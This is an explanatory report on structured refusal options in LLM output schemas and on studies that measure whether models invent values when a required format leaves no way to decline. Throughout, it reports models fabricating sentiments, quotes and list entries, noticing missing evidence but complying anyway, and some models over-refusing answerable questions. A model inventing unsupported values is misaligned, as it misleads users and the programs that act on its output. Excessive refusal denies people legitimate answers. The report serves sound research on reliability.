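# Structured refusal options in LLM applications and their effect on fabricated answers

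## What is a structured refusal option, and what counts as a fabricated answer?

A structured refusal option is a value or branch in a required output format that lets a language model indicate, in machine-readable form, that it is not answering. Developers need such options because many applications never show the model's text to a person. Instead, the model produces structured output, such as a label from a list, a database record, or the arguments of a function call, and another program acts on it. A model whose output must be either "yes" or "no" cannot indicate that it lacks the information to answer, and it may invent a value, as *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) found for most of the thirteen models it tested.

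### How an application asks for structured output

The application sends the model a prompt, containing the question and any documents, and a schema, which is a formal description of the form's fields and what each may contain. The form is usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. Developers commonly write the schema in JSON Schema (2022), a notation for defining the structure of JSON data. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the prompt contains the sentence "Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday", and the schema has fields for an event's name, date and participants. The model returns an object with those three fields, which a calendar program could load without anyone reading it.

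A required field is one that the output must contain. An enum is a field whose value must come from a fixed list. In JSON, null means "no value". OpenAI's service accepts only schemas that list every field as required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to let it be null. According to *JSON Schema*, the documentation for Ajv, a validator that checks JSON against schemas, allowing null in a field's type does not add null to its enum, so the developer has to list it there too. OpenAI's example of an optional temperature unit allows null in the type but lists only "F" and "C" in the enum. A validator that follows Ajv's rule would reject null there, though OpenAI's service may not.

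A model asked for a particular format may not keep to it. Constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. (A token is a word or piece of a word; models write one token at a time.) *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A program works out from the schema and the text so far which tokens may come next. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, the program masks the forbidden ones, and the system picks one of the rest and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker. In a yes/no field, for example, only tokens that lead to "yes" or "no" are allowed. Anthropic offers the same kind of guarantee, and its *Structured outputs* lists invalid JSON and missing required fields among the failures that constrained decoding prevents.

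Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of an answer. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks with and without it. Without it, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema; with it, all of them did. But one task called for two function calls, a web search and an email, and the smallest model made only the search under every condition. The incomplete output was valid because the schema required only one call. Another model made both calls and got full marks from the scoring program, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." These were very small models on a hand-made set of tasks, and larger models make fewer such mistakes. But whatever the model's size, constrained decoding can't check whether an allowed value such as "yes" is correct.

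### One question in three formats

Suppose a customer asks an insurance company's assistant whether their policy covers flood damage to a garage. The application finds two pages of the policy and passes them to the model. According to those pages, the insurer pays for flood damage to "the dwelling". They do not mention garages, and the page that defines "dwelling" is not among them.

The simplest format is one required field with two permitted values (the vertical bar means "or"):

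```
{ "covered": "yes" | "no" }
```

Neither value has support in the two pages, and the schema permits nothing else. The developer can add a third value:

```
{ "covered": "yes" | "no" | "cannot_determine" }
```

This is a refusal option of the plainest kind. The application learns that it has no answer, but not why. A fuller format gives the refusal a branch of its own. The model might fill it in like this:

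```
{
  "status": "not_answered",
  "reason_code": "missing_information",
  "missing": "The definition of 'dwelling', which would settle whether it includes a garage"
}
```

If the pages had settled the matter, the status would be "answered" and the object would contain a yes or no instead of the last two fields. The reason code is a label from a fixed list, which makes this a typed refusal, unlike "cannot_determine", which is a plain refusal. A program can branch on the code, for instance by searching the policy again, and the program or a human colleague can use the note to see what to search for. Choosing which reasons to put on the list is a separate design question.

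The term "structured refusal" comes from an unplanned result in Usman's experiments. Usman gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, with a schema that required the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, did not follow the schema and instead returned its own JSON object, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The object was machine-readable, but an application expecting the original three fields would still have failed on it. A structured refusal option adds such an object to the schema beforehand, so that a model can refuse without breaking the application.

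### Three events that go by the name "refusal"

Researchers call declining to answer "abstention." *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), gives three grounds for it: the question may be unanswerable from the available information, the model may lack sufficient confidence in its answer, or the request or response may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. In the survey's scheme, a system checks for all three and abstains fully if any check fails outright. But an application that receives only the abstention, without the reason, cannot distinguish missing information from a prohibited request.

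The flood question belongs to the first ground because the customer's request is acceptable but the evidence needed to answer it is missing. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle defective source passages, calls declining in such cases epistemic refusal. It distinguishes this from "compliance refusal", where a model declines because a policy forbids the content, which this report calls a safety refusal.

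The large providers already report safety refusals separately. OpenAI's responses include a "refusal" field when the model declines for safety reasons, since such a reply need not follow the developer's schema. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a response on its service ends with the stop reason "refusal" when classifiers intervene over a possible policy violation. These signals don't cover refusals in general, so a developer should not expect one for the flood question. OpenAI leaves that case to the developer. Its guide warns that a model always tries to follow the schema, which can produce hallucinated values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence instead.

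An application can also get no answer because the output is malformed. The model may hit its length limit halfway through a JSON object, or write prose where the program expects JSON. Sometimes that prose is a refusal for lack of evidence. When Usman gave Claude Haiku 4.5 required fields about the replies to a social-media post but no reply text, the model explained in prose why it could not fill them in, in all 40 trials. That explanation would help a human reader, but it causes an error in the parser, the program that reads the JSON. Usman therefore counts such outputs as format violations, separate from both fabrications and refusals within the schema.

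The distinction matters because missing evidence calls for another search or a question to the customer, while a broken object may only need a retry. Retrying the flood question with the same two pages just gives the model another chance to guess.

### What counts as fabricated

A fabricated answer is a concrete value or claim presented as if the material given to the model supported it, when it does not. A fabricated answer can still be true, because it is judged against that material.

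If the assistant answers "yes" and the missing page turns out to define "dwelling" as including any garage, the customer has received correct information. But another customer's policy might have the same two pages and a definition that excludes garages. The model's input would be the same in both cases, so it would have no basis for answering the two customers differently. No one at the company could trace the "yes" to a page and check it, either. A coin toss is right half the time on a yes/no question, so a test that scored only whether answers were true could count half of all invented answers as successes.

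Models answer correctly without sufficient supporting text often enough to distort measurements. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of the time correctly answered 35–62% of questions for which the supplied text was insufficient. Explanations included guessing on yes/no questions and picking from a short list of candidates. Many of the correct answers probably came from what the models had learned in training.

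That last group is the best objection to the definition used here. If someone asks a general-knowledge question and the retrieved text is poor, a correct answer from memory is still useful, and Joren and colleagues caution that refusing whenever the text falls short would lose these answers. I would not extend this to the flood question, because the customer asked about a particular policy, and training may have taught the model what policies usually cover but not what this one does. If an application allows general knowledge as evidence, its developer should say so in the prompt, and tests should then count general knowledge as support.

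Someone still has to decide whether the supplied text is enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues give a definition that does not require knowing the true answer. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. The context may be wrong, so a model that follows it can give an answer that is supported but false. The text must also make the connections that the answer depends on. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish that Bob was born there, and cover for "the dwelling" does not establish cover for the garage. Applying the definition at scale requires another model as judge, and the best judge that Joren and colleagues tried agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

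Usman avoids the need for a judge when scoring structured outputs by building inputs that lack the evidence. One input shows a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply, so any concrete statement about what the repliers think is a fabrication. A short program can then score the output by checking whether each field holds a concrete value or a refusal. Usman also uses matching inputs that include the evidence, which expose a model that refuses everything. The inputs without evidence are less realistic than the insurance pages, which contain a half-relevant clause about "the dwelling", as real documents tend to. A total absence of evidence is probably easier to notice than text that almost answers the question.

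### Four outcomes and three rates

Each question is either answerable from the supplied material or not, and the system either answers it or refuses. Suppose the insurance assistant handles 200 questions, of which the supplied pages settle 160:

| | System answers | System refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable** | 144 | 16 (false refusals) | 160 |
| **Unanswerable** | 10 (missed refusals) | 30 (correct refusals) | 40 |
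| **Total** | 154 | 46 | 200 |

Muhamed and colleagues define the two error rates by row, and Wen and colleagues define coverage over the whole table:

- Missed-refusal rate = unanswerable questions answered ÷ all unanswerable questions = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%.
- False-refusal rate = answerable questions refused ÷ all answerable questions = 16 ÷ 160 = 10%.
- Coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions = 154 ÷ 200 = 77%.

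Coverage depends on the mix of questions as well as on the system. If *p* is the share of answerable questions, then coverage = *p* × (1 − false-refusal rate) + (1 − *p*) × missed-refusal rate. Here that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77. Missed refusals are errors, but the second term shows that they raise coverage. If half the questions were unanswerable and both error rates stayed the same, coverage would fall to 57.5%, and the share of answers that lack support would rise from 6.5% (10 of 154) to about 22%. A test set with few unanswerable questions can therefore make a system look safer than it will be in an application whose document search often fails.

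Either error rate is trivial to bring to zero alone. A system that refuses everything never misses a refusal. A model that always complies with the bare yes/no field never refuses falsely, and its missed-refusal rate is 100%. Muhamed and colleagues found models from 2024 and 2025 spread out between these extremes. On their single-passage test, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 17.8% of answerable questions and answered 21.5% of unanswerable ones. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the answerable questions, with a missed-refusal rate of 4.3%. (Elsewhere they put GPT-4o's refusals at 88.4% of unanswerable questions, which would imply a rate nearer 12%; it is the more cautious model on either figure.)

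The table doesn't show how many of the 144 answers to answerable questions are correct. Wen and colleagues split that cell into correct and incorrect answers, and one of their measures, abstention recall, counts the incorrect ones as cases where the model should have abstained. If 14 of the 144 were wrong, recall would be 30 ÷ (14 + 10 + 30), or about 56%. The model would then have failed to abstain in 44% of the cases where it should have, well above the missed-refusal rate of 25%, so figures from studies that use the two measures are not interchangeable. Safety refusals need their own count outside the table, and so do broken outputs, since counting a parser error as a refusal would make an unreliable system look cautious.

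## Do models invent fewer answers when the format lets them refuse?

Some models invent fewer answers when the format lets them refuse, but most models in the main experiment on this question did not. Usman asked thirteen models questions that the input could not answer, using one JSON form with refusal values and one without. The refusal values cut fabrication sharply in two models and changed it by at most eight percentage points in ten. In the remaining model, fabrication rose from 0% to 58%. Later studies of other models and tasks found larger reductions, possibly because their prompts also told the models when to refuse.

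Developers noticed the problem before anyone measured it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, one developer reported that an email address field contained something else, and another suggested adding a branch called "insufficient_info". These reports can't show whether the format caused the model to invent an answer or whether it would have invented one in any format. Usman designed PhantomFill to distinguish between these possibilities.

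### One question, four formats

PhantomFill keeps the input and question fixed and varies only the reply format. In the first condition, the model writes two to four sentences of prose. In the second, it fills in a JSON form whose enums include the value "insufficient_evidence" and whose strings and lists may be null. In the third, the JSON form has no refusal values, and the model must pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote. Both JSON conditions request the format only in the prompt, so a model can still reply in prose. Usman also ran a fourth condition on a few open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), using constrained decoding to prevent prose replies.

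The inputs are forty invented social-media posts and twenty support tickets. The posts cover subjects such as health claims, urban policy and parenting, and the model has to describe how people reacted to them without seeing the replies. A control version adds three replies that agree with one another. The tickets give the customer's plan, the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts, but the message body reads "call audio not transcribed". The control version includes the transcript.

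Usman reports two main figures. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs on the required-only form that give concrete values for unanswerable fields. It resembles the missed-refusal rate, except that broken outputs stay in the denominator, so a model that never returns valid JSON scores 0%, the best possible result. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the fabrication rate on the form with refusal values. By that formula, broken outputs would count as uses of the refusal option. This is one reason to read both figures alongside the rate of format violations.

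A short program can score the JSON outputs, but prose needs a judge, so Usman used a language model with a rubric limited to fabrication. A second judge from another model family agreed with it on 93% of outputs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge correctly found no fabrication in the control posts. Still, because prose and JSON were scored differently, comparisons between them are less exact than comparisons between the two JSON forms.

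### What thirteen models did

The table gives the percentage of outputs with fabricated answers on posts without replies, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, except that Claude Opus 4.8 had 53 on each JSON form. "B" gives a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Prose | JSON with refusal values | JSON, required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
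| GPT-5.5 | 2 (0–13) | 0 (0–9) | 100 (91–100) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 (0–7) | 9 (4–20) | 13 (7–25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 (87–100) | 90 (77–96) | 90 (77–96) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 (40–69) | 58 (42–71) | 0 (0–9) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 (74–95) | 60 (45–74) | 100 (91–100) |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 (50–78) | 92 (80–97) | 100 (91–100) |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 (80–97) | 98 (87–100) | 100 (91–100) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 (83–99) | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) |
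| Mistral 7B | 82 (68–91) | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 (87–100) | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) | 100 (91–100) |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. When it answered in prose, it invented a public reaction once in 40 trials. When it filled in a form with required fields and no refusal values, it did so every time, reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had not been given. When the form included refusal values, it invented nothing. The input was the same in all three conditions, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 could detect that the evidence was missing, but it still filled in the field when the form had no option for reporting this.

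The open-weight models provide much weaker evidence about the format's effect, because eight of the nine already fabricated in 82–100% of prose replies, so the form could add at most 18 points. Ten of the thirteen models reached 100% on the required-only form, but eight of those ten already had high rates in prose. Usman's headline claim, that the form itself causes hallucination, therefore depends mainly on GPT-5.5, with some support from Gemma 4 e4B, which went from 65% in prose to 100% on the form.

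Two Claude models had low fabrication rates on the required-only form because they usually didn't fill it in. Haiku replied in prose in all 40 trials. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in seven. Usman calls the burden of the resulting parser errors a "refusal tax". GPT-5.5 on the form with refusal values was the only combination with no fabrications or format violations.

The intervals in the table probably understate the uncertainty. Usman generated the posts from templates, so the forty posts resemble one another more than forty from a real website would. The reported figures also contain small errors. For example, the interval of 0–7% for Opus in prose fits 53 trials, not the stated 40. Neither problem casts doubt on a jump from 2% to 100%, but both are reasons not to read much into a difference of five or ten points.

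### Did the refusal values help?

The fairest test compares the two JSON forms, since a program scores both and they differ only in the refusal values. GPT-5.5's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0%, and Gemma 4 26B's fell from 100% to 60%. Six open-weight models fabricated in every trial on both forms. The rates for Gemma 4 e4B, Phi-4, Opus and Sonnet changed by zero to eight percentage points.

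Haiku, by contrast, fabricated more often when the form included refusal values. It refused the required-only form every time, but fabricated answers in 23 of 40 trials once refusal values were added. A developer who added them to stop Haiku's parser errors would have got fabricated answers that trigger no error in more than half of these trials.

All nine open-weight models still fabricated in most trials, but Usman's claim in the abstract that they all ignore the refusal option is too strong. The figures show exactly that for six of them, but Gemma 4 26B is a clear exception. It declined to invent anything in 16 of 40 trials and did better on this form than in prose.

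Among the four closed models, the refusal option clearly reduced fabrication only in GPT-5.5. Sonnet's fabrication rate stayed at 90% with or without the option, Haiku's rose, and Opus's change from 13% to 9% is well within the margin of error. The claim that the option helps only "the frontier" therefore overstates how much it helps frontier models.

When the tickets came with transcripts, all four closed models filled in every required field correctly in 20 of 20 trials, so their refusals on the other tickets were responses to missing evidence. But this control used the required-only form. Usman does not report how often models chose "insufficient_evidence" for posts whose replies they could read, which would be the false-refusal rate of the option itself. That rate matters because in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown"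 option to answerable questions raised abstention by 34.5 percentage points, whereas changing the surface format of the question changed it by 1.7 points on average.

### Fixed lists, free text and minimum counts

On the required-only form for support tickets, GPT-5.5 made up the customer's sentiment in 20 of 20 trials, usable complaints in 3 of 20, and a quote in none. The quote field accepted free text, so the model could write "no quote available". The sentiment field was an enum, which left no room for a disclaimer.

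An output counts as fabricated if even one such field is invented, so GPT-5.5's rate on the tickets was 100%, although it invented only 23 of 60 field values. This measure is right for an application that acts on the sentiment field alone, but it makes the model look worse than it is if a person reads the whole record and sees two disclaimers beside one guess.

How bad a guess is depends on the field. A guess about sentiment can be partly defended in a way that a made-up quote cannot. GPT-5.5 reported that customers were "frustrated" after seeing a high priority and three earlier contacts, and a human agent might well suspect the same. But the schema recorded that suspicion as fact, though nobody had transcribed the call. If the field had been named "likely_sentiment", the model would have been asked for a guess, and Usman's scoring would arguably be too harsh.

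Usman concludes from these results that fabrication concentrates in fields that cannot express uncertainty. On this account, a schema checker that flagged every required enum without a refusal value would have caught every 100% result in the study. It would have caught the faulty schemas, but fixing them would not have changed the results for six of the open-weight models.

Usman classes lists with a minimum length as dangerous, along with enums, but PhantomFill's evidence for this is weak. GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of 20 trials, presumably because an entry in a list of strings can hold a disclaimer, as a quote field can. Barali and Paudel (2026) provide better evidence in *Padding to k*. They tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements. They asked for all items of one kind, such as the requests in an email, and varied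 the minimum number of entries in the schema.

The analysis covers documents with fewer true items than the minimum. With no minimum, 34.5% of lists already had too many entries, which is ordinary extraction error. Showing the models a minimum raised the share to 55.4%, and enforcing it with constrained decoding raised it to 90.1%. Most of the surplus entries were real text from the document, but not the kind of item requested. For an email with a single request, Qwen3.5-9B returned the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" as the third request. A program that checks whether each entry occurs in the source will pass this fabricated answer. When the models were shown a minimum, about half of all surplus entries passed such a check.

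Software libraries that validate structured output often send a failed reply back to the model with the error message. In the same study, when Barali and Paudel did this for lists shorter than the minimum, the share that Qwen3.5-9B returned with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, did so in 78.3% of cases, up from 14.0%. They did not test prose refusals like Haiku's, but automatic retries may also lead a model to replace an honest refusal with an invented value.

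### Crowds and customers

None of the three Claude models fabricated answers on the customer tickets in any format, although Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials. On the required-only form, Haiku and Sonnet each refused in prose in 20 of 20 trials, and Opus returned a JSON object of its own design, the behavior that structured refusal is named after. GPT-5.5 fabricated answers on the tickets in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with refusal values and 100% without them, the same rates as on the posts.

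Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing a person's words as harmful but describing a crowd as harmless summary. Usman also concedes a simpler explanation, which is that the ticket form requires a verbatim quote, making the fabrication hard to overlook. Another difference between the inputs could matter as much. Each ticket includes a note that nobody transcribed the call, but the posts have no such note, so a model has to infer that 870 replies exist and that none of them are in its input. A simple experiment could test this by adding "reply text not available" to the posts.

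Whatever the cause, a model's good result in one domain doesn't reliably predict its result in another. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a study of a tool for planning changes to genomes, tested models without tools on six figures that only the tool could compute, such as the predicted number of off-target sites. Haiku, which had refused PhantomFill's required-only form every time, made up 237 of 240 values.

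### Instructions and refusal values together

Usman tested whether an instruction could prevent fabrication without a change to the schema. The system instruction, given to six models, forbade them to infer sentiment and told them to state explicitly when no reaction data existed. On the required-only form, it made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Opus did not fabricate answers, with or without the instruction. Phi-4 went from 100% fabrication to 0% by setting every field to null, although the form did not allow null.

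Usman concludes that "the schema outranks the instruction", in contrast to prose, where the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. This contrast is less certain than these figures suggest, because the prose figures come from what Usman calls an earlier task framing, and the same six models average 57% fabrication in the main prose runs. The test on the required-only form had only ten trials per model, so even ten fabrications out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

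With refusal values in the schema but without the instruction, Phi-4 avoided fabrication in one of 40 trials. With the instruction but no refusal values, it avoided fabrication in all ten trials. So Phi-4 could leave fields empty, but it seems to have needed the instruction to do so. Usman does not report testing a model with both the instruction and the refusal values, which is the obvious next experiment.

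In one condition of a similar test by Barali and Paudel, constrained decoding enforced a minimum list length, but the schema allowed "N/A" as an entry and the prompt told the model to use it if the information was not available. The share of lists with too many entries, not counting "N/A", fell from 90.1% to 51.0%. Their nearest equivalent to PhantomFill's inputs is a set of 105 documents with no matching item, for which the schema required at least one entry. There the share of outputs that listed an item anyway fell from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the 34.9% that the same models produced with no minimum. About half the lists in the main test were still wrong, but these open-weight models clearly did not ignore the option.

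Both studies tested two of the same models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, which hardly used the refusal value in either. With "N/A" available, they still overfilled 89.6% and 83.0% of their lists, respectively. The other six models, which have 9 to 32 billion parameters, improved by 31 to 73 points. Very small models may be bad at using a refusal option. But size can't fully explain the gap between the studies' results, because Phi-4 and Ministral 3, the model that improved most, both have 14 billion parameters. The studies also differ in task and in the age of the models. The added instruction is a plausible cause of the gap, but nobody has isolated its effect.

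*PEN-STACK* also reports fewer invented values after coaching. Haiku's count fell from 237 out of 240 to none, and that of Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B, an open-weight model from Nvidia, fell from 240 to none. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is smaller than all but one of the models in PhantomFill, went from 233 to 5, so small models can evidently leave a field unanswered if the prompt leads them to.

An instruction can help even when the schema contradicts it. When Barali and Paudel showed models a minimum list length without enforcing it, and added a line telling them to list all available items if there were fewer, the share of overfilled lists dropped from 55.4% to 31.0%. That line gave the models something else to return, a shorter list, whereas Usman's instruction asked for an explicit statement that the data were missing, on a form with nowhere to put one. "The schema outranks the instruction" is therefore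 most safely read narrowly, to mean that an instruction not to invent often fails when the form leaves no valid way to follow it.

### When the decoder enforces the form

A model that fills in a form on request might only be cooperating with the prompt. To test this, Usman reran the posts with five open-weight models under constrained decoding, which made a prose refusal impossible. The models fabricated answers in 98–100% of trials when the form had no refusal values. All five fabricated answers in every trial when the form included refusal values, even though the decoder would have accepted a refusal in every field.

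These models never used a refusal value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, but they put "insufficient_evidence" in a fourth field, the level of controversy, 12 times. A typical one of these outputs gave the sentiment as positive, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody had written, and then reported insufficient evidence of controversy. Usman interprets this as a sign that the models can produce the value but don't use it where it would replace an answer.

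That goes beyond the data. Qwen2.5 7B produced nine of the twelve cases and Llama 3.1 8B the other three. The remaining three models never used "insufficient_evidence", so they show no selectivity. The pattern in the other two may have a more mundane explanation. Most posts of this sort suggest an obvious sentiment, but their level of controversy is harder to guess, so the alternatives to "insufficient_evidence" may have been less probable in the controversy field. Usman reports which values the models chose but not how probable the alternatives were, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

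Usman's total of 203 trials is also inconsistent, since five models with 40 trials each make 200. A sixth model, Gemma 4 e4B, returned mostly empty output under constrained decoding, and Usman excluded it. The extra three trials may be non-empty outputs from that model. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions, because the three main fields contain no refusals either way.

### Why would a format override honesty?

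Usman argues that models invent answers because developers train them to follow a schema as a hard constraint, and advertise perfect compliance, but train abstention only as a soft preference. In this account, when the two conflict, the model follows the schema unless it was trained for that specific conflict. The main evidence is the Claude family, in which Haiku refused to fill in the form, the larger Sonnet filled it with invented answers, and Opus, which is larger still, mostly refused. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training choices and that model size does not predict it.

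The experiment can't establish this, because it did not vary training. Three models from one company are too few to rule out an effect of size, and Usman gives no parameter counts for them. Usman also ran the closed models through command-line coding tools (Codex for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code for the others), which may add system prompts that users can't see. Usman argues that such prompts would only make the measured effect smaller, but it is not clear why, since a prompt written for a coding agent could just as well push a model to complete whatever it has started.

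Other work gives the explanation some indirect support. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared one-word answers in prose with answers in JSON, without enforcing the format. Asking for JSON made the answers more conventional. Their average surprisal, a measure of how unexpected an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The effect appeared for JSON and XML, which developers train models to use when delivering answers to software. It was absent for YAML and CSV, and it reversed for an arbitrary wrapper that has no such use. The paper tentatively attributes the effect to training for tool use. If that is right, a request for JSON can shift a model towards stock answers even when no field is required, though the study measured variety, not honesty.

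There is also evidence that models notice the shortage of items and comply anyway. When Barali and Paudel let Qwen3.5-9B write out its reasoning before answering, the share of overfilled lists rose from 43–47% to 81–83%. A phrase search found mentions of the shortage in the reasoning for 88–89% of those overfilled lists. At least for this model, the results fit Usman's view that the failure lies in compliance rather than comprehension.

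The format seems to matter only when the model lacks the evidence it needs. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* measured how often models corrupted flight details, such as departure times, that a travel application had already retrieved. Over 200 trials, it found no overall difference between Markdown text, a block of JSON and a schema enforced through the provider's interface.

### Have the findings held up?

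PhantomFill is a preprint by a single independent researcher, Usman, and no one appears to have rerun its items. In late July 2026 its Hugging Face page had no comments and no linked models or datasets. A replication would take little effort, since Usman released the generator, the scoring program and more than 4,500 outputs, and says the test runs in minutes. *Padding to k* is the closest thing to a follow-up. It confirms that a required form can push open-weight models into false entries, but contradicts the blanket claim that such models ignore a refusal value. It tested no closed models, so the most striking result, GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, still rests only on Usman's data.

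For models released since, the nearest evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain, first with the correct answer listed and then with another wrong answer in its place. When the correct answer was listed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models 36–49% and OpenAI's newer Astra 63%. Removing the correct answer raised the eight models' abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for two of them.

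GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to the one model that had used PhantomFill's refusal values perfectly, picked a wrong answer on at least 88% of the questions that had no correct one. Astra abstained on far more of these questions, but also on most of those that still had their correct answer. Multiple-choice science questions test scientific knowledge, while PhantomFill tests whether a model detects that a document is missing, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. In both, though, how often a model takes the refusal option depends heavily on the model, so a developer who changes models would have to measure it again.

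## Do "null", "not stated" and "none of the above" work as refusals?

A model can decline to fill in a single field by writing null, "not stated" or "I don't know", and still complete the rest of the form. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) told sixteen models to reply "I don't know" to questions about simulated videos if the evidence was insufficient. With this instruction, all sixteen refused more of the unanswerable questions, and their accuracy on the answerable ones changed by at most two percentage points. It is less clear how well such values work in document extraction, because the main results of recent benchmarks do not show how often models invent values missing from the document.

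### Present, null or missing

Document extraction means copying facts from a document, such as an invoice or a contract, into the fields of a schema. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington et al., 2026) distinguishes three states for each field: present if it holds a value, null if the output explicitly marks it as empty, and missing if the output leaves it out. The output is compared with a human-written answer key. It is an omission if the key has a value and the output lacks the field, and a hallucination, or fabricated answer, if the key has null and the output has a value.

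Null works as a refusal, but a missing field does not. A missing field may mean that the model found nothing, skipped the field or reached its length limit. If the schema requires the field, leaving it out also makes the whole object invalid. Null, however, is a false refusal of that one field if the document does contain the value.

Suppose an invoice gives its number, the supplier, the total and a purchase order number, but no due date. Two models fill in the same form:

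| Field | Invoice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 1047 | 1047 | 1047 |
| Supplier | Hall Ltd | Hall Ltd | Hall Ltd |
| Total | €1,240 | €1,240 | €1,240 |
| Purchase order | 3381 | 3381 | null |
| Due date | (none given) | 14 June | null |

Each model gets four of the five fields right, so each scores 80%. But Model A invented a due date, perhaps by adding the usual 30 days, and a payment program would act on it. Model B missed a purchase order number that a clerk can look up in a minute. Counting fabrications and refusals separately shows this difference. Model A fabricated the only absent value and refused none of the four stated ones, while Model B fabricated nothing and refused one of the four. A company that pays invoices automatically would probably prefer Model B, and one that only wants a searchable archive might prefer Model A.

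A single accuracy score can also make a model that extracts nothing look accurate. If a form has 20 fields and a typical invoice supplies six of them, a model that returns null for every field scores 70%.

### What the extraction benchmarks measure

Ferguson and colleagues argue that omission and hallucination carry different risks and should be counted separately, but their published results don't separate them. They tested six models on 35 PDF documents and report how many outputs were valid and how many fields passed. Only 4.6% of field evaluations passed, and most of the failures were unrelated to omission or hallucination. Company financial reports, with a schema of 369 fields, made up 84% of the evaluations, and no model produced a valid object for any of them. The two Claude models scored zero on credit agreements because Anthropic's service rejected PDFs of that length. Among valid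 outputs, which came from the easier documents, 72.9% of fields passed, and the remaining 27.1% still combines invented, omitted and misread values.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extraction from text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts. Its main measure is the share of values in the answer key that the output matches exactly. The best model reached 83.0% on text, 67.2% on scanned pages and 23.7% on transcripts. The missing 17% on text is not a fabrication rate, because where the key has a value, a null and an invented value both score zero. "United States" also scores zero where the key has "American", and list items must be in the right order.

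Even a perfect refusal option would not prevent every invented value, because it helps only when the document lacks the answer. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the participants in a meeting gave their target market as people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35", though no one had mentioned 25 as the lower limit. The transcript contained the answer, so null would have been wrong too. Errors like this one have to be caught by checking the output against the source.

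Each of the 995 test emails in *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) contains every value the schema asks for, so every null is a mistake and the benchmark cannot measure fabrication in absent fields. Its results do show that fewer empty fields need not mean better data. With the schema only in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 14B, an open-weight model, left out at least one value in about 43 emails and got at least one wrong in about 541. When the software also enforced the schema, the number of emails with a missing value fell to about 3, but the number with a wrong value rose to 631, and the number of perfect outputs fell from 433 to 364.

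Tenckhoff and colleagues chose between prompts by deducting two points for a missing value and one for a wrong value. Under this rule, a guess loses fewer points than a null even if the guess is always wrong. This does little harm when every answer is in the email, but a developer who applied the rule to real invoices would be selecting for models that invent due dates. In explaining a different score, Tenckhoff and colleagues themselves warn that a wrong value "can silently corrupt downstream logic".

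Barali and Paudel's list experiments are more informative about absent items, since they show that letting a model write "N/A" can prevent many but not all invented answers in extraction.

### When every blank gets a default

Some developers fill unknown fields with a default instead of a refusal value. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Apple researchers' test of extraction from images, uses this convention in its prompt. If the model can't extract a required value, it should use the schema's default if there is one. Otherwise, it should choose the first value on the list for an enum. For other types, it should use a placeholder that fits the schema's constraints, usually 0 for a number, false for a yes/no field, "#" for text and 1 January 1970 for a date. The model may return null only if the schema allows it.

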